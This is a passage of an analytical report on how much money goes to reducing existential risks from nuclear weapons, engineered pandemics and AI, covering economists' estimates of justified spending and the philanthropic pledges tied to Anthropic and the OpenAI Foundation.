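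Toma argues that philanthropy and governments do different jobs. She writes that governments follow narrow national interests, so someone outside them has to check their decisions. Philanthropy can also pay for unofficial talks when diplomats are not speaking to each other. The 47% figure is therefore probably more accurate for independent research and unofficial diplomacy, while the 0.4% figure is more accurate for work such as guarding plutonium, on which governments already spend far more than any foundation could.

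Some spending belongs on both sides of the comparison. A weapons budget can also pay for locks and secure communications that make an accidental launch less likely. Supporters of deterrence regard the whole arsenal as a way to prevent war.

AI developers do not want their products to cause a catastrophe, whereas states buy nuclear weapons because they are dangerous enough to deter enemies. AI companies may invest in safety to protect their customers and reputation, but a nuclear-armed state has no similar reason to make its weapons harmless to its enemies. Reducing the nuclear danger means persuading governments to change which weapons they buy or how they plan to use them. A few well-placed experts might achieve that at little cost, so the enormous ratio of weapons spending to philanthropic funding does not prove that philanthropists need to spend billions.

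### How much investment in biotechnology is dangerous?

The closest equivalent in biotechnology to a nuclear weapons budget is investment in synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. SynBioBeta, an industry network, counted about $18 billion raised by start-ups in the field in 2021, at the peak of an investment boom. The table divides that sum by several measures of protective spending, all of them 80,000 Hours' estimates except the Coefficient Giving figure. The ratios are rough because the figures come from different years.

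| What counts as protection | Amount | Synthetic biology investment divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Measures most useful against the worst pandemics | Under $100 million a year | Over 180 |
| Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments, 2026 to September | Over $150 million | Under 120 |
| All philanthropy for pandemic prevention | About $1 billion a year | 18 |
| All spending that would help against the worst pandemics | Probably under $10 billion a year | Over 1.8 |
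| All spending on disease outbreaks, 2024 | About $130 billion | 0.14 |

Government money changes the comparison even more for biotechnology than for nuclear weapons. If the whole $130 billion counts, the world spends about seven times as much on outbreaks as investors put into synthetic biology in its peak year. Much of that money would do little against an engineered pathogen, so the 0.14 ratio makes protection look stronger than it is. The ratio of 180 is also misleading, because it compares a very selective count of protective spending with all investment in the technology.

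Any ratio for biotechnology depends mainly on how much of the industry one considers dangerous. Most synthetic biology companies make things like medicines, food ingredients and industrial chemicals, and their work carries no risk of a global catastrophe. If 1% of the $18 billion paid for work that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen, the risky investment would be $180 million, slightly more than Coefficient committed to biosecurity in the first part of 2026. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true share.

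The danger can also grow while spending falls. Moorhouse and colleagues report that the price of DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, has fallen about 1,000-fold since 2000. Scientists have already used mail-order DNA to recreate horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. As the tools get cheaper, more people can afford to attempt something similar. A project whose cost falls from $1 million to $1,000 adds less to total investment but may pose a greater risk.

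The most capable AI systems still require very large budgets. Investment therefore indicates the pace of dangerous development better in AI than in biotechnology, though still imperfectly.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the McDonald's restaurant

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord also wrote that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had a smaller annual budget than an average McDonald's restaurant, a comparison that people often repeat. The body is the small support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty. Ord compared the unit's budget of $1.4 million, from the convention's financial documents for 2019, with the cost of running a restaurant, about $2.8 million, from McDonald's annual report for 2018.

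The restaurant figure is roughly the average amount McDonald's spent on each restaurant it ran itself. The same calculation for 2024 gives about $4 million. Ord's comparison would have become false only if the convention's budget had nearly tripled since 2019. That is unlikely, because in 2022 member states agreed to add only one post to the support unit.

The unit also receives money beyond its regular budget. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, says the unit seeks voluntary contributions, for example to help African countries carry out the treaty. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* describes a three-year project with similar aims that Canada began in March 2026, worth 4.5 million dollars, presumably Canadian. That is about US$1.1 million a year, equal to most of the unit's regular budget in 2019.

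Ord's comparison is accurate about the unit, but governments spend far more than its $1.4 million budget on preventing biological attacks, through their own health agencies, laboratories and intelligence services. The unit's budget is small mainly because states have given it little to do. It supports meetings and helps countries carry out the treaty, but it has no inspectors because the convention has no formal system for checking whether members comply.

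Many people call the convention weak for that reason. CBW Events, which publishes daily reports from the convention's meetings, accepts that the treaty lacks a proper institution and formal verification, but credits it with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. A treaty can discourage governments from building weapons even if its office is tiny, but it probably does less to stop a small group acting in secret, which is the threat that worries many existential risk funders most.

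Member states are negotiating ways to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August they still had much to settle before a December deadline. If they agreed on inspections, the unit would need many times its present budget. Without such an agreement, a large donation could pay for more training and advice, but it couldn't give the unit the right to enter a laboratory.

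### How existential risk funders divide their money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round shows how strongly some funders now favour AI. Sorting the 89 organisations it recommended by their recent work gives this approximate split:

| Area | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biological risk | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war | $0.2 million | Under 1% |
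| Everything else | $2.1 million | 6% |

Several organisations work in two areas, so the AI total could be from $28.2 million to $30.6 million, depending on how one divides their grants. Even the highest count leaves less than $300,000 for all catastrophic risks other than AI and biology.

This fund is unusually focused on AI, but Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 are similar, with several times as much for AI as for biosecurity. This pattern is fairly new. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund awarded more for biological risk and recovery from catastrophe than for AI.

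Whether this split makes sense depends partly on how one counts other people's spending. Suppose returns are logarithmic and doubling spending on any of the three risks removes the same fraction of that risk. Total risk would then fall fastest if the world divided its spending in proportion to the size of each risk. On Ord's estimates, AI would receive three times as much as biological risk and 100 times as much as nuclear risk.

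The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI 11 times as much as biological risk, but the rule applies to the whole world's spending. If the world spends $10 billion a year on protection against the worst pandemics, biological risk already receives several times as much as AI safety, and the next dollar should go to AI. If only the most useful $100 million counts, biological risk receives too little and should get the next dollar. Two donors who accept all of Ord's estimates could still disagree about where to give.

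Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown from well below nuclear funding to well above it. In 2016 philanthropists gave $45.9 million for nuclear issues, according to Manifold, about seven times that year's estimate of $6.56 million for all AI safety spending. In 2025 they committed $566 million to AI safety, about 12 times Toma's average for nuclear work. Most of that change came from new AI money. MacArthur decided to leave nuclear funding before most of the growth in AI funding, and for reasons to do with its own goals, so the AI boom did not cause its departure. But the donors who later gave hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety did not replace the nuclear funding that MacArthur withdrew.

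Biosecurity has done better than nuclear work because Coefficient also treats it as a priority. The amount biosecurity receives can grow even as its share of existential risk funding shrinks. This also makes biosecurity more dependent on one donor. No other funder in this community gives enough to make up the loss if Coefficient moved its biosecurity money to AI.

Some of the shift came from existing organisations changing their work. Several past grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund have moved into AI in the last year or two, so a grant to the same group may now count as AI funding. Nuclear funders have also taken up AI. Longview's nuclear fund gives particular attention to the effects of AI on nuclear weapons, including command systems and the risk that a crisis will escalate. A grant for that work could count as either nuclear or AI funding.

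## How much spending on existential risk would be justified?

American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Using that value, the Stanford economist Charles Jones concluded in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its output every year to lower the chance of extinction from AI. That is about $300 billion, roughly 160 times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

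### From $10 million a life to 5% of output

The $10 million figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, not from the price of a particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

By the same reasoning, escaping a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each American. That is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. The payment would protect all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more, so it is less strange than it sounds. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

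Jones also compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP when facing a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is higher. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk. It doesn't measure how much risk money can remove, so Jones built a model to address that question.

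### How Jones's model works

A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk for a fixed number of years. At the end of that time, either everyone dies or everyone lives on. Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk along a curve, which can be written as

remaining risk = *δ* × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^*g*]

where *g* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The other symbols are in the table, with the values Jones gave them.

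| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *δ*: risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| *φ*: share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| *ξ*: share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves the reducible part that remains. Spending one year's GDP leaves a total risk of 0.75%, and spending two years' GDP leaves 0.625%.

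The person should go on spending until another dollar would do equal good either way. Jones writes this as

*u′*(*c*) = −*δ′*(*x*) × *β* × *V*

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects (*V*), which *β* discounts by about 1% a year. Each dollar given up hurts more than the last, so someone who has already cut consumption by a tenth values the next dollar about 23% more than before. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

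With these values, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The amount falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the calculation gives weight to one future generation as large as the present population.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When the model included one future generation, the best amount was at least 1% in 84.2% of runs.

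The 65.1% is a share of the combinations Jones chose to test, not the probability that spending 1% would be worthwhile. He treated every value within a range as equally likely, but nobody has evidence that spending a year's GDP is as likely to remove 90% of the removable risk as 10% of it.

### What 1% of output means in dollars

A New York Times article on the paper, reprinted in DT Next as *Future-proofing*, compared the $300 billion with an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on AI's existential risk in 2024. On those figures, actual spending was about 0.03% of what Jones thought justified. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, said spending was too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

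The gap has since narrowed. Philanthropists' expected $1.85 billion for 2026 is about 0.6% of $300 billion, which is about 160 times as large. Including the illustrative $500 million for company safety work reduces that factor to about 130. In slides from August 2025, Jones also called a smaller figure, $100 billion a year or a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". That is still 54 times the philanthropic total. But even the full $300 billion is less than half of the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect in 2026.

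### Does the model count the full cost?

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the opening argument, which values a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones assumes the spending provides ten years of protection but measures the value of life against a single year's consumption, so the calculation counts ten years of payments as one. If all ten years are counted, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents. In a rough recalculation over Jones's ranges, some spending is worthwhile in about 15% of cases, not 67%.

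Much of the conclusion still holds if the risk is higher. In the large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With a risk of 5% instead of 1%, the corrected model gives an optimal spending level of about 8% of GDP a year. Keeping the risk at 1% but including one future generation gives about 2.5%.

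Jones also offers a shortcut that doesn't use the curve. He assumes that raising spending by 1% would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, and gets a best amount of 1.8% of GDP. If the spending must continue for ten years, this falls to about 0.2% of GDP, or $50 billion, a year, which is still far above present spending. Spending at least 1% of GDP is therefore justified only if the risk is well above 1%, people not yet born are given some weight, or spending reduces risk more effectively than Jones's baseline assumes.

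### What ordinary government accounting supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley begin with a list of measures a government could fund. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The calculation uses Toby Ord's estimates of the risks from AI and engineered pandemics, and his estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century.

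Their programme would cost the United States about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence in the US government's 2023 budget request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| Monitoring waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
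| Reducing nuclear risk | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |

Suppose the programme lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since at least five in nine people would die in a catastrophe, this prevents about 181,500 expected deaths among 330 million Americans. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and discount that benefit by 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

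The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and accept that the programme would avert a catastrophe in at least one. On the cautious figures, the programme would still break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more likely, and with a standard value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would then be over 20 times the cost. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a funder of this work, but readers can check each step of the calculation except the effect on risk.

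The argument is firmest for pandemics, because pandemics large enough to justify the spending have already happened. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. If such a pandemic comes about once a century, lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures would cost.

It offers less support for spending on AI safety. About 94% of the programme's cost is for biological risks, and the AI portion averages only $1 billion a year, an amount Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. However, that figure is a rough cost for projects Shulman and Thornley had in mind, not an estimate of the most that would be worth spending.

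Some arguments for spending on existential risk avoid relying on future generations because voters would not accept the policies that follow. If the loss of all future people outweighs everything else, governments should cut pensions and medical care to buy tiny reductions in extinction risk. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

### A third of research budgets

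Another proposal ties safety spending to what developers spend on AI. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), a group that includes several of the world's leading AI researchers, want major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their budgets" into assessing and reducing risks, according to the press release carried in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, was published in *Science* in May 2024.

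The proposal to spend a third on AI safety makes sense only for AI research budgets, not for unrelated expenses such as Amazon's delivery costs. In 2025, OpenAI's spending on research and development and Anthropic's spending on computing for training and research totaled about $23.5 billion. A third of that is $7.8 billion, which is nearly 14 times what philanthropists committed that year but about a fortieth of Jones's $300 billion.

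A fixed share has practical advantages. It makes the companies that create the risk pay for reducing it, it grows as they grow, and it puts safety researchers close to the most capable models. However, one-third is a rule of thumb. A company might find that a tenth of its budget paid for every useful safety project, or that half was too little. It could also meet the target by relabelling reliability work it would have done anyway. The proposal covers social and economic harms as well as loss of control, so only part of the third would go to preventing extinction.

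### How much do these calculations rest on guesses?

All these calculations need an estimate of the risk. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that no historical frequencies exist for such events, so most studies rely on heavy assumptions, simulations or expert opinion. Expert opinion on AI is fragile. Shulman and Thornley concede that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when a question was reworded slightly. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, lists several possible biases and quotes a complaint by Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, that many of the survey's questions were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk.

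Uncertainty about the risk does not by itself justify spending nothing. A 50% chance that the risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is 10% average 5%, which would still justify spending large sums if the money reduced the risk effectively. The more serious problem is that nobody has measured how far $1 billion of alignment research lowers the chance of extinction, whereas scientists can test a vaccine and estimate how many lives it will save. Lashkari adds that many of the proposed remedies would change how companies develop AI, so they would delay its benefits as well as require research funding.

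Governments might also refuse to spend as much as these calculations justify. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compares Jones's price with US spending on defence against asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion and halved the risk from dangerous asteroids. Dividing the cost by the expected American lives saved over ten years gives about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach implies for the same period. Her calculation treats asteroids big enough to destroy a city as if they would kill all Americans, but excluding them raises the figure to only about $1.2 million.

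The low spending may mean that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. It may also mean that they find tiny probabilities hard to judge, in which case the low spending is a mistake rather than a preference. Chevalier also points to free-riding between countries, the public-good problem described earlier. AI makes this problem worse, because if one country slows development for safety, others may speed up to take its customers.

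### Could the money save more lives elsewhere?

A regulator accepts a safety rule if it saves a life for less than $10 million. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that a donor could save a life from malaria by spending $5,000 on bed nets, one two-thousandth of the regulator's threshold. A project can therefore easily pass the regulator's test and still be a poor use of charitable money.

Shulman and Thornley's programme would save 5 million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each, if it lowered the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they think more likely, each life would cost $16,000 to save, still three times as much as with bed nets. On Jones's baseline curve, even the first dollars spent save lives at about $1 million each, counting everyone on Earth.

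AI safety spending could still be as cost-effective as bed nets. To save lives at $5,000 each, $1.85 billion would have to prevent about 370,000 expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, that means lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 22,000. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a year of safety work removes a thousandth of that chance, the reduction is 1 in 20,000 and the two causes are about equal. If the work removes only a ten-thousandth, bed nets would be the better choice unless future generations are counted.

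### Thorstad's three errors

Advocates of existential risk reduction often reply that future generations matter enormously. Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10 million billion future lives, cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives today. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such estimates are far too high, even for someone who accepts that more happy lives are better.

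The first error is about time. Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to get the risk in every century below about two in a million, and nobody alive today can do much about the risk a million years from now.

The second is to ignore other risks. Suppose that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, and that a project cuts this century's risk to 19%. If an advocate assumes that humanity will last a million years (10,000 centuries) if it survives this one, the reduction seems to be worth 100 centuries of human existence. But the 20% risk returns every century, so if humanity survives this century, it can expect only four more. Counting the present century, survival is worth five centuries. One percentage point of that is five years, or 1/2,000 of what the advocate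 claimed.

Oddly, this example implies that the more dangerous the future is, the less long-term value there is in surviving the present century. Anyone who stresses the long-term benefits must therefore assume that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% now but falls permanently to 0.1% after this century, surviving this century yields about 1,000 more centuries in expectation, and the same project adds ten centuries. Thorstad calls this assumption of temporary danger the Time of Perils Hypothesis and mostly leaves it aside, but much of the argument from future generations depends on it.

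The third error is to assume that people will fill the space available. Birth rates are falling in most countries, and one projection he cites puts total future births at only 20–30 billion, even without a catastrophe.

Thorstad applied the first two corrections to a well-known estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. One version of the original estimate put the cost at $18–50 per year of life saved. If the background risk is 20% and the programme affects only the present century, the cost rises to $35,000–100,000. Global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

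Thorstad's corrections don't affect Jones's baseline or Shulman and Thornley's main calculation, because both leave out future generations. They are also compatible with the modest concern for the future that Jones tested. A 20% risk each century still leaves about 40 billion expected future lives, or five times the present population, while Jones added only the equivalent of one present population. Thorstad's argument weakens claims that extinction risk outweighs every other cause by a factor of millions.

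### How much money can the field spend well?

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend well in a given period. If a safety researcher costs $300,000 a year, the $1.85 billion for 2026 would pay for about 6,200 researchers, and Jones's $300 billion would pay for a million. No country could find a million qualified researchers, and most of those it did find would have no one to supervise them.

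Growing the field is hard even at a much smaller scale. If it doubled its capacity every year, it would take more than seven years to grow 160-fold. At 50% growth a year, it would take more than twelve years, longer than the ten years Jones allows before the risk arrives. Researchers can retrain from nearby subjects in months, but a manager who can choose good projects and lead a team usually needs years of experience, so extra money can raise managers' pay without increasing their number.

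Grantmakers are scarce too. Each grantmaker at Coefficient Giving currently handles about $23 million a year, and at that rate, spending $300 billion a year would require about 13,000 of them. Funders also claim that good projects go unfunded, as Longview did for nuclear work. That is compatible with a shortage of grantmakers, since some good projects may go unfunded because no one has had time to evaluate them.

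The rapid growth in funding in 2026 is the best available test of how much money the field can absorb, though the evidence is still thin. The Survival and Flourishing Fund exceeded its forecast and Coefficient's commitments jumped, so funders have not run out of places to send money. But commitments don't measure what recipients achieved. A new organisation with $160 million could expand the field by training newcomers or weaken smaller groups by hiring their experienced staff, and grant totals would look the same either way. Better evidence would be the number of new researchers who stay, the results they produce, and whether the last projects a funder approved were nearly as good as the first.

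Work that needs computing can absorb money faster than work that needs people, because a group can rent more chips within weeks. Governments, unlike philanthropists, could stockpile protective equipment, pay for inspections under an AI treaty, or require companies to develop AI more slowly. Jones asks whether slowing down might be an effective strategy, and his model would count the lost output as spending, like the output lost during Covid-19. A country could "spend" 1% of GDP by delaying AI without hiring any researchers, although it would have to persuade voters and other countries to accept the delay.

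### The best total and the next dollar

The best total to spend on reducing existential risk is the amount beyond which another dollar would not be worth spending. Economists could agree on that total and still disagree widely about the value of the next dollar spent today, which is what matters to a donor.

Suppose that 1% of GDP is the best total. If returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier calculations, a dollar given now does about 160 times as much good as the last dollar of the $300 billion, which is a strong argument for donating immediately. If returns follow Jones's baseline curve, it does only about 7% more good, which suggests that a donor could do far more good with bed nets. Jones assumed the shape of his curve, so his paper does not establish which case is closer to the truth.

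GiveWell's figure of $5,000 per life saved has the opposite limitation. It applies to the next dollar spent, so it is of little use to governments deciding on a large total. At that price, $300 billion would save 60 million lives in a year, which is about how many people die worldwide from all causes. Bed nets can't prevent that many deaths, so global health charities would also run out of cheap opportunities long before they had spent $300 billion.

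Bottlenecks can lower the value of an additional dollar even when total spending is far below the ideal level. If a research group has no manager free to supervise new staff this year, another $1 million may go unspent. Spending that money on training managers could make later donations more useful, especially if the large gifts expected from AI fortunes arrive.

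## What follows when the donors' money comes from AI companies?

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the shares that the company, its founders and its staff had promised to give away were worth about $248 billion. That is more than 130 times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. But the $248 billion is the total pledged rather than one year's giving, most of the holders can't sell yet, and almost none of it has a stated purpose related to existential risk. Its value also depends on the commercial success of frontier AI, so a rise in AI share prices now increases both the money pledged to philanthropy and the investment in AI.

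### Safety donors who backed AI developers

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, supported both OpenAI and Anthropic early on. They received no shares for the $30 million they gave OpenAI in 2017 because it was a grant to a nonprofit. The grant was large for the nonprofit at the time, which had expenses of $51 million in all of 2018, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*.

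In 2021 Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round, this time as an investor. Tuna told Forbes India that the couple had backed both laboratories before it was obvious either would make money. At the time, both laboratories presented themselves as focused on safety.

Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, invested in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and in Anthropic, whose 2021 funding round he led. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) groups Moskovitz and Tallinn with the founders and investors who are speeding up the industry while paying for work on its effects.

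These deals are hard to classify when comparing safety funding with AI investment. The 2017 grant counts as philanthropy and the 2021 purchase as investment, although each gave money to a young laboratory that promised to build AI carefully. The nonprofit that received the grant now controls a company that spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025.

### What Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised

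Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The table uses the $83 share price.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When money could start to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has put the shares into a company it owns | No timetable |
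| Employees' pledges | $20 billion (estimate) | Employees still have to make the gifts | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion (estimate) | Promised, but dependent on employees' gifts | After employees give |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Not legally binding | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, 5% of Anthropic as of June. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this form allows more kinds of giving than an ordinary charity would. Anthropic has said the fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

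About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that a long-serving employee gives, and one for each that a newer employee gives. The $20 billion and $46 billion in the table are estimates by the news site TechCrunch, adjusted to the $83 price. The matching figure is firmer because Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares for matches, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

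Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. The company's prospectus calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that these pledges together cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. The estimates in the table add up to about 17%, so the founders or staff may have pledged more than outsiders estimate.

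Even small movements in the share price can change the value of these holdings by billions of dollars. TechCrunch valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the matches at $156 billion on 19 November, when the shares traded at about $95. By 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64, and the same shares were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in the whole of 2026.

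### From the OpenAI Foundation's stake to its grants

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received a 26% stake in the company when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The foundation's actual spending is much smaller than its headline figures.

| Date | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $130 billion | Stake |
| February 2026 | Over $180 billion | The same stake at a later valuation |
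| October 2025 | $25 billion | Pledge with no time frame |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Plan for one year |
| March to October 2026 | $855 million | Grants the foundation says it distributed |
| June 2026 | Over $130 million | Grants for "AI resilience" that it was finalising |

The $855 million figure comes from a spokesperson quoted in La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). Since the foundation's $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, "distributed" may include money recipients have not yet received. Even so, the figure is more than 100 times the $7.6 million the nonprofit granted in 2024.

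The sum is still tiny compared with the value of the foundation's stake. Those shares gained at least $50 billion between October and February, twice the $25 billion the foundation has pledged. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to fulfil that pledge.

### How much of this money is for existential risk?

The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme comes closest to existential risk, but it is much broader. Manifund says it covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. If the programme's whole $130 million counted as work on existential risk, it would be 15% of what the foundation says it has distributed and less than 0.1% of the value of its stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, nearly twice the amount the foundation has named.

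The foundation gave more to the study of AI's effects on jobs and the economy, setting aside $250 million in May. Its record before the reorganisation is too small to show much. Observer (2026) found two safety grants in its 2024 giving, $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley.

Anthropic has said that AI could pose existential risks, but it has not named reducing them as a purpose of its Public Benefit Fund. The only example it has given of what the fund might do is help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company because the work has both commercial value and public benefit. Its other recent promises include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on employment, $150 million to place early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. None of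 these is aimed at existential risk. In 2026 Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending and would not be included in a total for philanthropy.

Employees of AI companies are the most likely source of new money for AI safety. Staff and institutions that TechCrunch interviewed expected many gifts to go to AI safety and groups linked to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined.

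But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are preparing for the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is building a supply chain for the cheap mobile phones its recipients would need, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. If employees and the company sent a tenth of their $66 billion to existential risk reduction over ten years, the field would gain about $660 million a year. That would be a large increase, but less than Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026.

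### The $37 billion a year estimate

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the best-known forecast of AI philanthropy in May 2026. As TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* explains, she added the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees to get about $370 billion. She then assumed that they would give away 10% a year:

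$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

Ransohoff also noted that the amount could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

The asset figure has held up well. The OpenAI Foundation's February stake and the November price for Anthropic give about $358 billion, excluding the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced after Ransohoff wrote.

The 10% is much more doubtful. In its first year, the OpenAI Foundation plans to give about 0.6% of what its stake was worth in February. If all the donors gave at that rate, $370 billion would yield only about $2 billion a year. New foundations usually need time to hire staff and choose projects, so the long-run rate will probably be higher than 0.6%. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

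The forecast covers giving to all causes. If donors gave $37 billion a year and sent 5% of it to AI safety, AI safety would receive $1.85 billion, as much as the thirteen funders expect to commit in 2026. If they gave $2 billion and sent the same share, it would receive $100 million, less than Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has repeated the forecast, putting it at roughly $40 billion a year. But he told Smith he had "basically no idea" what would happen, because Anthropic's donors will each make their own choices.

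The prospect of large future gifts can change what other donors do today. Because returns diminish, a dollar given before a large inflow of money does more good than one given afterwards. Transformer reports that in December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who leads a biosecurity project, made this argument about Anthropic's wealth.

Coefficient has acted on similar reasoning in global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, says that Coefficient and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028, partly because they expect other funders to bring considerably more money to such programmes. The argument works for AI safety only if the new donors will fund that too, and a donor who doubts they will should keep some money for later.

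### How mission hedging works

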